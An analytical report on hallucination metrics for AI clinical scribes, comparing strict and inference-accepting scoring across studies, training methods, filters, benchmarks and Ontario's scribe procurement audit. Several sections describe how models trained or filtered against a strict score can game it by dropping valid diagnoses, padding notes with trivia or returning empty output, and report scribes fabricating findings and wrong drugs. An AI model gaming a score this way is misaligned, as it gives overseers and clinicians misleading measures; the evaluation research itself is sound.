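In its results, Augnito reports an average rate for each judge and for the annotators, and charts the rates for individual notes. It doesn't report uncertainty intervals, the number of annotators or how often they agreed. The results also omit the name of the model that wrote the notes. The choice of model matters because a model that invents less will have a lower rate under any rule, and a larger share of its strict rate will come from rewordings and inferences.

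The missing confidence intervals matter little for the main result. If the rates across the 100 notes had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, each average would have a margin of error of about two points either way. The 26-point fall would be far outside that margin, but the 1.3-point gap between the new judge and the annotators would be within it, so their close agreement could be partly luck. The agreement would also mean less if Augnito refined the new prompt on the same 100 transcripts, and it mentions no separate set in its results.

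Augnito says the 1.3-point gap is consistent with the variability expected between annotators, but it reports no measurement of that variability. *VeriFact* (2025), a study that checked claims in generated clinical text against patients' records, does report how often each pair of its clinicians agreed.

Agreement on this kind of question can be poor. In a vendor study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. With agreement that low, a different group of annotators might have given Augnito a noticeably different human rate.

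The results also depend on how researchers put the question to clinicians. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians seem to be much harsher when they see the alleged errors first. Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians alleged errors, some of which the study's reviewers had upheld and some dismissed. One clinician called 29 of 30 genuine, and the other called all 16 genuine. The clinicians called all 13 dismissed errors genuine. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians asked to check a flagged error may tend to accept it.

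Augnito's 10.4% could therefore be too low if its annotators started without any flags, or too high if they started from a judge's flags. The results don't show which they did.

### Evidence from other notes

Nobody seems to have repeated Augnito's experiment. The closest to an independent check is a small Spanish study, which avoids the problem of changing several things at once. In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026) took ten discharge reports for rehabilitation patients, eight by GPT-5.2 and two by doctors, and split them into phrases. Each phrase received one of three labels: supported by the patient's progress notes, a "deduction" that a clinician could reasonably make, or a hallucination.

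Both rates come from the same set of labels and differ in whether deductions count as errors. The AI reports came from three prompting methods: a single prompt, one prompt per section, and a two-stage method that extracted each section's facts before writing it.

| Reports | Phrases | Deductions | Hallucinations | Strict rate | Inference-accepting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, single prompt | 252 | 55 | 16 | 28.2% | 6.3% |
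| AI, prompt per section | 488 | 123 | 7 | 26.6% | 1.4% |
| AI, two-stage | 153 | 23 | 17 | 26.1% | 11.1% |
| All AI reports | 893 | 201 | 40 | 27.0% | 4.5% |
| Doctors | 297 | 33 | 67 | 33.7% | 22.6% |

For the AI reports, the rate falls from 27.0% to 4.5%, a sixfold drop, compared with roughly fourfold in Augnito's experiment. Rewording probably explains little of this drop, because the source clinical notes were already in medical language. The three prompting methods have nearly the same strict rate. The two-stage method does slightly better than the others on it, although it had the highest share of hallucinations.

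The results come from ten reports, with only two or three for each method, so the ranking could easily change with more. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They give no agreement figure for the labels, and their methods section doesn't say who assigned them. The doctors' high rate comes from just two reports, and the doctors may have known things about their patients that never reached the progress notes. Still, the study supports Augnito on the main point. It looked at a different kind of document in a different country, and a clinician could reasonably deduce most of the AI-written content that a strict rule would reject.

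Comparing a scribe's note with a clinician's note instead of the transcript can also inflate the hallucination rate. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight note generators this way, then checked the apparent additions against the transcripts, which supported 92% of them. These false alarms came from using the wrong source, so they are not evidence about inference, but they are another reason to distrust a high rate until someone has checked the flagged claims.

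The size of the drop also depends on which inferences count as valid, and some of Augnito's choices are debatable. It accepts "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the sample consultation mentions vital signs. Gupta and colleagues list a fabricated normal examination finding among the errors that can harm patients. Augnito also accepts a plan to order a blood sugar test when the symptoms suggest diabetes. The test may be medically appropriate, but the note is inaccurate if the doctor didn't order it.

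Even the ulcer diagnosis would probably fail under another rule that accepts inference. Fox and colleagues publish the instructions they give a judge in their commercial evaluations. The judge accepts paraphrases, standard summaries and conclusions that follow directly from the transcript, but must flag a diagnosis that the doctor is still investigating. In one example, a patient has had chest pain for about a year, the doctor orders heart tests, and the note records stable angina. The judge should flag the note because the tests are meant to establish whether the patient has angina.

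The case of the man with stomach pain is similar because he is still waiting for tests. The doctor's other decisions make the case for an ulcer somewhat stronger, but the acid-reducing drug also treats reflux. The ulcer diagnosis is a valid inference under Augnito's rule, but would most likely be an error under the other rule unless the note said "possible".

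## Does penalising unsupported content suppress clinical reasoning?

A strict penalty for unsupported content gives developers a reason to remove clinical reasoning, because deleting a sound diagnosis improves a note's score as much as deleting an invented allergy. There is little evidence that notes lose reasoning this way. *Beyond Literal Summarization* names overcorrection as a risk, but Augnito trained no model to test it. In the clinical experiments that come closest to testing it, models mostly produced fewer hallucinations without omitting more source facts. But those experiments didn't count valid inferences, so they could have missed a loss of reasoning.

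### From a score to a different note

Developers can use a hallucination rate to train a model, through either reinforcement learning or preference training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several notes for the same consultation, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write notes like the higher-scoring ones. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of notes in which the one with fewer flagged claims is marked as better. Neither method gives the model the judge's reason for flagging a claim. If notes without a diagnosis keep scoring higher, the model will tend to leave the diagnosis out.

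Choosing among prompts can have the same effect without any training. A developer writes several prompts, tries each on the same consultations, and keeps the one with the lowest hallucination rate. Under a strict scoring rule, that is likely to be a prompt that tells the model to add nothing beyond the transcript.

A filter is more direct. After the model writes a note, a judge checks each claim and software deletes any the judge flags. (Abridge, another scribe company, has a system that corrects flagged claims automatically.) If the judge is strict, the filter removes valid inferences even if the model's reasoning was fine.

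Inferences may also be easier to remove than fabrications. An unspoken diagnosis appears in the assessment but is never named in the transcript, so a model can easily learn to avoid it and a filter can easily catch it. An invented detail like the sample note's "15 pack-year history" is harder to spot because it resembles what the patient said.

### A note with 40 claims

Suppose a note contains 40 claims. The transcript states 26 of them, 10 are valid inferences and 4 are fabrications. A strict judge flags all 14 inferences and fabrications. The table shows how the rate changes if a developer alters the note in different ways.

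| Version of the note | Claims | Strict rate | Share of claims that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 14/40 = 35% | 4/40 = 10% |
| Every inference deleted | 30 | 4/30 = 13.3% | 4/30 = 13.3% |
| Every fabrication deleted | 36 | 10/36 = 27.8% | 0% |
| 20 trivial stated claims added | 60 | 14/60 = 23.3% | 4/60 = 6.7% |

A developer who chose by the strict rate would pick the version with no inferences, even though it still contains all four fabrications and they make up a larger share of the note. Deleting every fabrication, which is what a patient would want, improves the strict rate by only about seven points, less than padding the note with trivia does.

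If the judge is accurate, the last column is also the inference-accepting rate. This rate gets worse when the inferences are removed and drops to zero when the fabrications are removed.

In the sample note, the lost claims would include peptic ulcer disease, reflux disease, the advice to treat *H. pylori* without penicillin, and the suggestion of a specialist referral if the symptoms persist. The note would still list the symptoms, the examination and the doctor's orders. A colleague who saw the patient four weeks later would learn that the doctor had stopped the ibuprofen and ordered a breath test, but would have to work out why. The penicillin allergy would still be on record, but the colleague would have to connect it to the choice of antibiotics without a reminder. Deleting "alert, in no acute distress" would do no harm if the doctor never made that observation.

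The rates in the example resemble Augnito's averages for the strict judge and the annotators. But the example treats every extra flag as an inference, whereas many of Augnito's extra flags were for rewordings. A note would lose little if the model replaced those rewordings with the patient's own words. With fewer inferences among the flagged claims, deleting the inferences would lower the strict rate by less than in the example.

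### Hallucinations and omissions in 450 notes

Developers who worry about incomplete notes usually count omissions as well as hallucinations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They all worked for Tortus AI and were testing prompts for its documentation product. Their platform, CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI), lets doctors label errors in notes so that developers can compare versions of a system. The wider framework also sorts errors by type and estimates their potential harm, using methods from medical device certification.

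The study included 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, which produced 450 notes. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of them, though clinicians wrote the notes for one experiment. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript had no evidence for it. A sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. Either kind of error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

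| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was much more likely than an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A developer who tracked only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors in these notes.

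Neither count would reveal overcorrection, however. The search for omissions starts from the transcript, so it would miss a diagnosis that nobody said aloud. If "peptic ulcer disease" were removed from the sample note, the omission count would stay the same and the hallucination count might fall. The doctors probably did penalise some inferences. They put 20 of the 191 hallucinations in a "causality" category, for cases where the model speculated about the cause of a condition without explicit support. A claim that ibuprofen caused an ulcer could easily have ended up in that category.

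### Two prompts, many differences

In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, omissions often didn't rise when hallucinations fell, which suggests that avoiding hallucinations doesn't always mean leaving content out of a note. The table compares three ways of writing notes from 25 consultations.

| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
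| 8 | Revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Extract a list of facts, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

Hallucinations and omissions both fell between experiments 3 and 8, and both were far more common in experiment 5. In another series, revised prompts cut major omissions from 61 to none and minor omissions from 130 to 54, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3. But compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor. Clinicians' notes also had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model's. So there is no fixed trade-off between the two, and a bad method can make both worse.

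The improvement from experiment 3 to experiment 8 doesn't reveal what caused it. Asgari and colleagues say they aim to change one thing at a time from the baseline, but these two prompts differ in many ways. The later one:

- replaced a long list of headings with a SOAP template
- asked for a problem list that gives each condition a status, such as "suspected", "confirmed" or "unknown"
- told the model to be highly detailed, to keep quantities, and to record drug allergies and important negative findings
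- dropped a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death
- dropped an explicit ban on linking conditions to causes unless the physician had done so.

Asking for more detail and more negative findings would probably reduce omissions by itself. The fall in major hallucinations might be due to chance. If five errors landed at random in two equal sets of notes, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 37.5% of the time. The fall in omissions is too large to attribute to chance so easily, but any of the changes could have produced it.

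The comparison also had no prompt that left the model free to infer. Both prompts included an instruction, in capital letters, not to add anything that wasn't in the transcript. The prompt for experiment 8 specified "the diagnosis the physician has identified". In the sample consultation, the doctor never names one for the stomach pain, so a model that followed the instruction would leave the diagnosis out. The doctors checking the note would find neither a hallucination nor an omission there. A prompt could therefore cause overcorrection while every number improved, although Asgari and colleagues' results don't show how often this happened.

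### Training on clinical text

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this on clinical text, though several experiments come close. A direct test would involve training one copy of a model against a strict score and another against one that accepts inferences, then comparing the valid inferences in their notes.

The closest study is from Oracle Health AI. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write SOAP notes. GPT-4o had already listed the claims in each dialogue. It then split each note into claims and checked them against the dialogue. The reward was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the note's claims that the dialogue supported) and recall (the share of the dialogue's claims that the note covered).

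| Test consultations | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 84.4% → 89.9% | 64.6% → 69.2% |
| ACI-bench | 88.6% → 90.8% | 65.2% → 69.7% |

The trained model's notes had fewer unsupported claims and covered more of the dialogue than the original model's. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but preferred each model's notes about equally often for factuality. Penalising unsupported claims therefore needn't produce emptier notes, at least when training also rewards coverage. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't train a version that penalised unsupported claims without rewarding coverage, so their results don't show what would happen in that case.

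Recall protects stated facts, but it doesn't protect inferences, because the list of claims a note should cover comes from the dialogue. Suppose the dialogue behind the 40-claim note also contains 40 facts, and the note covers 26 of them. If the judge counts inferences as unsupported:

**original note: precision 26/40 = 65%, recall 26/40 = 65%, F1 = 65%**

**every inference deleted: precision 26/30 = 86.7%, recall 65%, F1 = 74.3%**

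**every fabrication deleted: precision 26/36 = 72.2%, recall 65%, F1 = 68.4%**

The reward still favours deleting the inferences. The trained model may have kept its diagnoses anyway, since GPT-4o may have accepted some of them as following from the dialogue. But the rise in recall isn't evidence that the model kept them, and Jhaveri and colleagues don't report inferred diagnoses separately.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested preference training on a different task. Their models turned a doctor's account of a hospital stay into plain-language discharge instructions for the patient. A detector marked possible hallucinations in a draft, the model revised it, and training then taught the model to prefer revised drafts to originals. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in Llama 3.1 8B's summaries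 before this training and 15 after. Their relevance ratings rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, which suggests that the summaries hadn't become emptier.

Only unsupported content improved, falling from 21 items to 7, while contradictions stayed at 8. This may be because the detector, MedCAT, matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source, and a sentence can contradict the source while using the same terms. Such a tool would also flag a diagnosis the source didn't state, however reasonable.

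Less reasoning can be lost in this task than in a scribe's, because the doctor's account normally contains the diagnoses already and the model rarely needs to infer one. The revision prompt included instructions not to infer new diagnoses, but also to add important facts missing from the draft. The second instruction could account for the higher relevance. Seethakantha and colleagues didn't count omissions.

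Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, had two medical students mark everything unsupported in 100 summaries written by doctors. They then removed or replaced those passages. Llama 2 70B produced 1.55 hallucinations per summary when trained on the cleaned summaries, against 2.60 when trained on the originals. The number of missing key facts (3.73 against 3.77) and the length (96 words against 98) barely changed.

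So the model hadn't cut its hallucinations by writing less, but some of what it stopped writing may have been useful. Hegselmann and colleagues print a pair of summaries as an example and say that all but one of the marked items could count as reasonable advice. That seems generous, because one item was an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that wasn't in the source. Still, their protocol already allowed general medical advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, so a fully strict rule would have removed more.

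### What doctors add

Developers have a good reason to penalise unsupported content. Models often learn from documents written by doctors, who include things that aren't in the source. When Seethakantha and colleagues simply trained their model on clinicians' discharge instructions, its hallucinations nearly doubled, from 29 to 57. The model learned to add details as the doctors had, but without their knowledge of the patients.

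Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much doctors add when they write discharge summaries. They used a language model to check every fact in the doctors' summaries of 200 hospital stays against the earlier notes. It found support for only 6,301 of 33,522 facts, or 18.8%. For summaries that two language models wrote from the same notes, it found support for 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts. The models included about as many supported facts as the doctors did, but only 3,603 and 4,340 unsupported ones, compared with the doctors' 27,221.

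The check required direct support and didn't accept a fact just because it was clinically plausible. It can't show how much of the doctors' additional content was reasoning, because discharge summaries also contain follow-up plans, last-minute changes to medication, and things the patient said on the day. A model can't infer most of those and shouldn't try. But an equally strict reward would treat about four-fifths of what these doctors wrote as hallucination, including any clinical reasoning it contained.

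Rewarding good clinical reasoning directly may keep penalties for unsupported content from suppressing it. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model trained by interviewing simulated patients. An automated evaluator graded each consultation on 28 clinical criteria, including some for diagnosis, and the reward included penalties for safety failures and missing information. The rate of hallucination penalties fell from 46.5% to 3.1%, while the score for psychiatric assessment roughly doubled to 0.673 out of 1. The rate at which the model left out critical questions also fell, though only from 96.9% to 60.6%.

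A model can therefore make fewer unsupported statements and also write better assessments. But the reward favoured good assessments, so the result provides little evidence about how a hallucination penalty alone would affect them.

### Rewards for factuality outside medicine

Researchers have studied such rewards more closely in general question answering. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained only for factual precision learns to write much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Their own results are more mixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

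| Training | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten sampled answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported facts by a quarter, consistent with the warning about loss of detail. Rewarding precision increased detail, but the judge rated the answers lower because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the reward fixed this problem.

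The reward formula may explain why the answers didn't shrink. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with fifty scores 50/51. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this favours longer answers when precision is equal. A plain hallucination rate doesn't penalise short answers in this way, so a note with a single correct claim gets a perfect score.

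Amatya and colleagues retrained five published methods, including Chen and colleagues', on the same small model. With minor exceptions, none significantly beat the untrained model. FAITH, a method that uses short quiz answers as its training targets, did worst. The model trained with it made an average of 0.6 claims when asked for a biography, down from 27.6 before training. Precision alone would still have ranked it first of all the models, at 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained one. The training examples caused the drop in claims, not a penalty for unsupported content.

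The original paper on another method, FLAME, reported that it improved factuality without reducing helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the factuality gain but not the helpfulness result. Their FLAME model's answers won 37.7% of comparisons with a model that had ordinary training, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. For the comparison on a shared model, they trained each method only once and on a smaller budget than its developers had used, so full-scale training might give better results.

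These experiments are only loosely comparable with clinical notes. They are more lenient than a strict rule because they check claims against web searches, so a true statement counts as supported even if the prompt never mentioned it. But in both settings, models tend to get worse at whatever the reward doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues' model gave less relevant answers, and a scribe trained on a strict score could well make fewer clinical inferences, even if the score also counts omissions.

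### Filters that delete

Filters show the downside of strictness most clearly because they can only remove content. Conformal filtering, one family of methods, sets a cutoff using answers that have already been checked, aiming for a chosen share of responses, say 90%, to contain only supported claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that between 56% and 76% of responses were fully supported without a filter, across two models and three sets of general-knowledge questions.

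| Target | Fully supported responses | Claims kept | Responses with anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89–91% | 20–60% | 32–78% |
| 95% | 96–97% | 4–31% | 10–51% |

The filter met its targets, but at the stricter target it deleted at least two-thirds of the claims and left about half or more of the responses empty. An empty response counts as a success because it contains no errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) criticises standard factuality measures for this and proposes also reporting how many responses are not empty and whether what remains is enough to answer the question.

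A hospital might not notice if its scribe left a few lines out of a note. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, avoids this by marking doubtful sentences for a clinician to review instead of deleting them. In one example, from an ACI-bench consultation, it marked 6 of the summary's 33 sentences. Two were unsupported. The other four were treatment plan items that the consultation supported but the judge had given low scores. A clinician could keep those four after a quick look, whereas an automatic filter would have deleted them along with the two real errors.

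## Do inflated rates mislead decisions about deployment?

An inflated hallucination rate can push a good system over a fixed limit, so that the buyer rejects it, or rank two systems in the wrong order, so that the buyer picks the worse one. Simple arithmetic shows that both errors are possible, and a benchmark of general-purpose summaries suggests that models differ enough for wrong rankings to be a real risk. There is little evidence that either error has happened to a hospital. In the best-documented purchase of scribes, in Ontario, the buyer gave accuracy very little weight. In Texas, the authorities objected to a hallucination rate that looked far too low.

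### The same inflation for every system

Suppose a hospital tests three AI scribes that fabricate 3%, 6% and 12% of their claims, and strict scoring adds 25 percentage points to each rate, giving 28%, 31% and 37%. The ranking is still correct, so a hospital that has already decided to buy the best of the three will choose the right one. The ranking would also stay the same if strict scoring multiplied every rate by the same factor.

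Inflated rates become misleading when a hospital applies a fixed limit. A hospital that rejects any scribe with a rate above 10% would reject all three, although only the third should be rejected.

On average, Augnito's notes would fail that limit under the strict judge (35.2%) and pass under the judge that accepts inference (9.1%). They would also narrowly fail by the annotators' count of 10.4%, so even the two figures that Augnito describes as near parity would lead to opposite decisions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* calls the strict rate "well above clinically meaningful thresholds" but doesn't specify a threshold. A threshold would also need a stated scoring rule and unit.

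One solution is to set the limit with the same rule that produces the score. The hospital could apply the strict rule to notes its own doctors wrote, then require the scribe to do no worse. If 30% of the claims in the doctors' notes were never said aloud, a scribe at 28% would meet the limit.

The AI discharge reports in the Spanish study would have passed such a test, because their strict rate was lower than the doctors'. But a limit based on doctors' notes lets the scribe include as much unsupported content as doctors do, even though it lacks their knowledge of the patients and could be fabricating that content.

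### When the order reverses

Strict scoring probably inflates some models' hallucination rates more than others, because some models infer more. In this made-up example, each model writes 100 claims.

| | Fabrications | Valid inferences | Strict rate | Inference-accepting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 25 | 27% | 2% |
| Model B | 6 | 5 | 11% | 6% |

Model A's hallucination rate under the strict rule is more than twice model B's, but model B fabricates three times as often. Over 1,000 notes of 40 claims each, model A would produce 800 fabrications and model B 2,400. A hospital that bought model B for its lower strict rate would give its doctors 1,600 more fabrications to catch.

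More generally, let *f* be a model's fabrications and contradictions per 100 claims, and let *v* be the acceptable claims that the strict rule flags, whether valid inferences or rewordings. Model A is the safer model if *f* is lower for A than for B. The strict rule nevertheless ranks A below B when:

**v(A) − v(B) > f(B) − f(A)**

In the example, 20 is greater than 4, so the order reverses. If model A had made only nine valid inferences, the two models would have tied at 11%, and with fewer than nine, model A would have had the lower rate. Rewordings can also change the order. If the judge reads very literally, a model that writes "dyspnea" will score worse than one that writes "breathless", even if they infer equally often.

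The same formula shows how large a gap a buyer can trust. If *v* differs between two models by at most five points, a strict gap of more than five points means that the lower-scoring model also fabricates less. But a buyer can't know *v* without having someone read the flagged claims, and that reading also gives an estimate of *f*. In the example, a clinician could tell which model fabricates less by reading 100 flagged claims from each, and would find about 7 fabrications for model A and 55 for model B.

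How often the order reverses depends on whether models that infer more also fabricate more. If they do, strict scoring exaggerates the differences between models but usually ranks them correctly. That pattern is plausible, since a model that readily goes beyond the source may add fabrications as well as sound inferences. But a more capable model might draw more sound inferences and fabricate less, and strict scoring would then make it look worse by counting those inferences as hallucinations.

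The Spanish study has a small reversal of this kind. Its two-stage prompting method had the lowest strict rate but the highest share of hallucinations. The method with one prompt per section produced 10.2 percentage points more deductions and 9.7 points fewer hallucinations, so its strict rate was slightly higher. The gap was so small that one more flagged phrase in the two-stage reports would have eliminated the reversal.

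### Two models with the same score

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older study of ordinary summaries, offers a clearer case. It started from a popular public leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising short passages. The researchers took summaries by ten models from eight families and chose the ones on which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed most. They reasoned that detectors can already find the obvious cases, so human effort is better spent on the hard ones. The annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, marked individual passages and wrote down their reasons.

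The annotators had more than one label for content that departs from the source:

- *Unwanted* content is a hallucination that a reader would not accept. It includes contradictions and unsupported additions.
- *Benign* content isn't in the source, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would find it acceptable or even welcome.
- *Questionable* content is a borderline case, where people could reasonably disagree about whether it's a hallucination at all.

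Benign content is the closest thing here to valid inference, though it draws on everyday knowledge instead of medical training. Two of the models scored the same when every label counted against them, but very differently when only unwanted content did.

| Model | Summaries with any label | Summaries with unwanted content | Benign or questionable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.61% | 49.18% | 34.43% |
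| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.61% | 70.49% | 13.12% |

Counting every departure from the source gives a tie, so someone might reasonably choose Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download and run. But Qwen2.5-7B did 21 points worse on unwanted content alone.

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 61 summaries per model. At that size, Claude had 13 more summaries than Qwen with only benign or questionable content, and Qwen had 13 more with unwanted content, so the two tied on the strict count. If one more of Claude's summaries had contained a harmless addition, Claude would have ranked below Qwen on that count.

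With samples that small, the 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so Qwen was probably worse, but perhaps by much less. How Bao and colleagues chose the summaries matters more. Detectors tend to disagree about borderline content, so the sample probably has far more of it than a model's ordinary output does. A sample with less of it might show a smaller difference between the two counts. The selection also explains why the rates are so high, and it must partly explain why most detectors scored close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

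The labels are another weak point. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that agreement among FaithBench's annotators was imperfect overall and low for benign and questionable content, the two labels that make the counts differ. It also reports some outright annotation errors. Both models date from 2024, and neither was summarising a consultation. FaithBench is good evidence that the choice of rule can change a comparison between real models, but weak evidence of how often this would happen with the scribes on sale now.

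An automatic judge can also distort a ranking. In the follow-up study, the judge, FaithJudge, tended to miss hallucinations, and it missed more for some models than for others. It flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen models than human annotators had labelled unwanted. A ranking based on this judge would make those models look better than they are, even if every model inferred equally often. The judge also labelled many benign summaries as consistent with the source, so the researchers used it only for yes-or-no verdicts. A yes-or-no judge that passes benign content works partly like a rule that accepts inferences, regardless of its instructions.

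Researchers still compare medical systems on pooled rates. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) scores the written reasoning of AI systems, and its overall rate counts any claim with at least one of several error labels. If the reference material neither supports nor refutes a claim, the judge searches 346,691 passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls and reads the 20 best matches. If those passages don't support or refute it either, the claim counts as a "factual fabrication".

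The search improves on a strict rule because it should confirm general medical facts, such as that long-term use of ibuprofen can cause ulcers. It is less likely to confirm a conclusion about one patient, because no textbook describes that patient. A system that reasons more about the individual case could therefore have more of its claims labeled fabrications. The study's judge agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This is evidence that the judge applied the labels much as the annotators did, but it doesn't show that an unsettled claim is a fabrication.

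### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Ontario's purchase of ambient scribes is unusually well documented because the province's auditor examined it. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, drew up a list of approved vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy, though they remained free to use other products. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) criticised how the agency had chosen the vendors.

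Bidders first declared that their products met certain requirements, including having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did moved on to a scored stage, which included a test of note-writing. Every vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its scribe had produced. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

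All 20 of the vendors that won approval had at least one kind of inaccuracy in their notes:

- Nine fabricated content. Some notes suggested therapy or blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others reported "no masses found" or said the patient had anxiety, which the recordings didn't discuss.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so across both.

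These are counts of vendors, so "45% hallucinated" doesn't mean that 45% of notes or claims were wrong. If a scribe fabricated something in about a quarter of its notes, a check of two notes would have roughly a 45% chance of finding at least one fabrication. Two recordings per vendor are also too few to show reliably which scribe was best.

The vendors passed anyway, for a simple reason. They needed 371 of 530 points, and accuracy was worth 20.

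| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Bias controls and security documents | 40 | 8% | 16 |
| Business, including price and training | 28 | 5% | 23 |
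| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| **Total** | **530** | **100%** | **405** |

A vendor's presence in Ontario counted almost eight times as much as the accuracy of its notes, and accuracy had no minimum score. The average approved vendor finished 34 points above the pass mark, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393 points.

In this case, the buyer underweighted accuracy rather than being misled by an inflated rate, because a harsher or more lenient count of hallucinations could have changed a vendor's total by at most 20 points. That would have been enough to disqualify a vendor close to the passing score. But the published scores are for approved vendors, so a bidder that narrowly lost because its evaluators were too strict wouldn't appear in them.

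Some of the nine vendors might look better under a more lenient rule. Augnito accepts a suggested specialist referral as standard care, even though the doctor in its sample consultation never mentions one. The Ontario evaluators reasonably objected to similar additions. "No masses found" is harder to excuse because it reports the result of an examination. The anxiety could have been a fair inference or an invention, depending on what the simulated patient said.

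Even if a lenient rule had cleared all nine vendors, it would not have cleared the twelve that recorded the wrong drug, because that is a contradiction under any rule. The mental health details would also still have been missing.

The test may also have undercounted the scribes' errors. Vendors produced their notes offline, without a live demonstration, and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the results, but there is no evidence that any did.

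#### What critics made of the audit

Most of the replies to the audit concerned whether the errors mattered in practice. According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors occurred while officials were reviewing the scribes, not during appointments. That's true, but the test was meant to predict what would happen during appointments, and the agency approved the products after seeing the results.

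Doctors made a stronger objection in Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, points out that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have improved a great deal since. He and Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, also say that the doctor remains responsible for checking the note, much as with dictation or a medical student's draft.

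A doctor's review can catch a wrong drug, but how often it does is less clear, because physicians missed many planted errors in the research that Fox and colleagues describe. Ontario's approved scribes also didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed a note, and the Auditor General recommended requiring this.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, thought news coverage had focused on the wrong finding. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most important finding was the agency's reliance on what vendors said about themselves. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no independent security audit. Raza and Spithoff also cite a report by the Investigative Journalism Foundation that one approved vendor had used testimonials from doctors who didn't exist.

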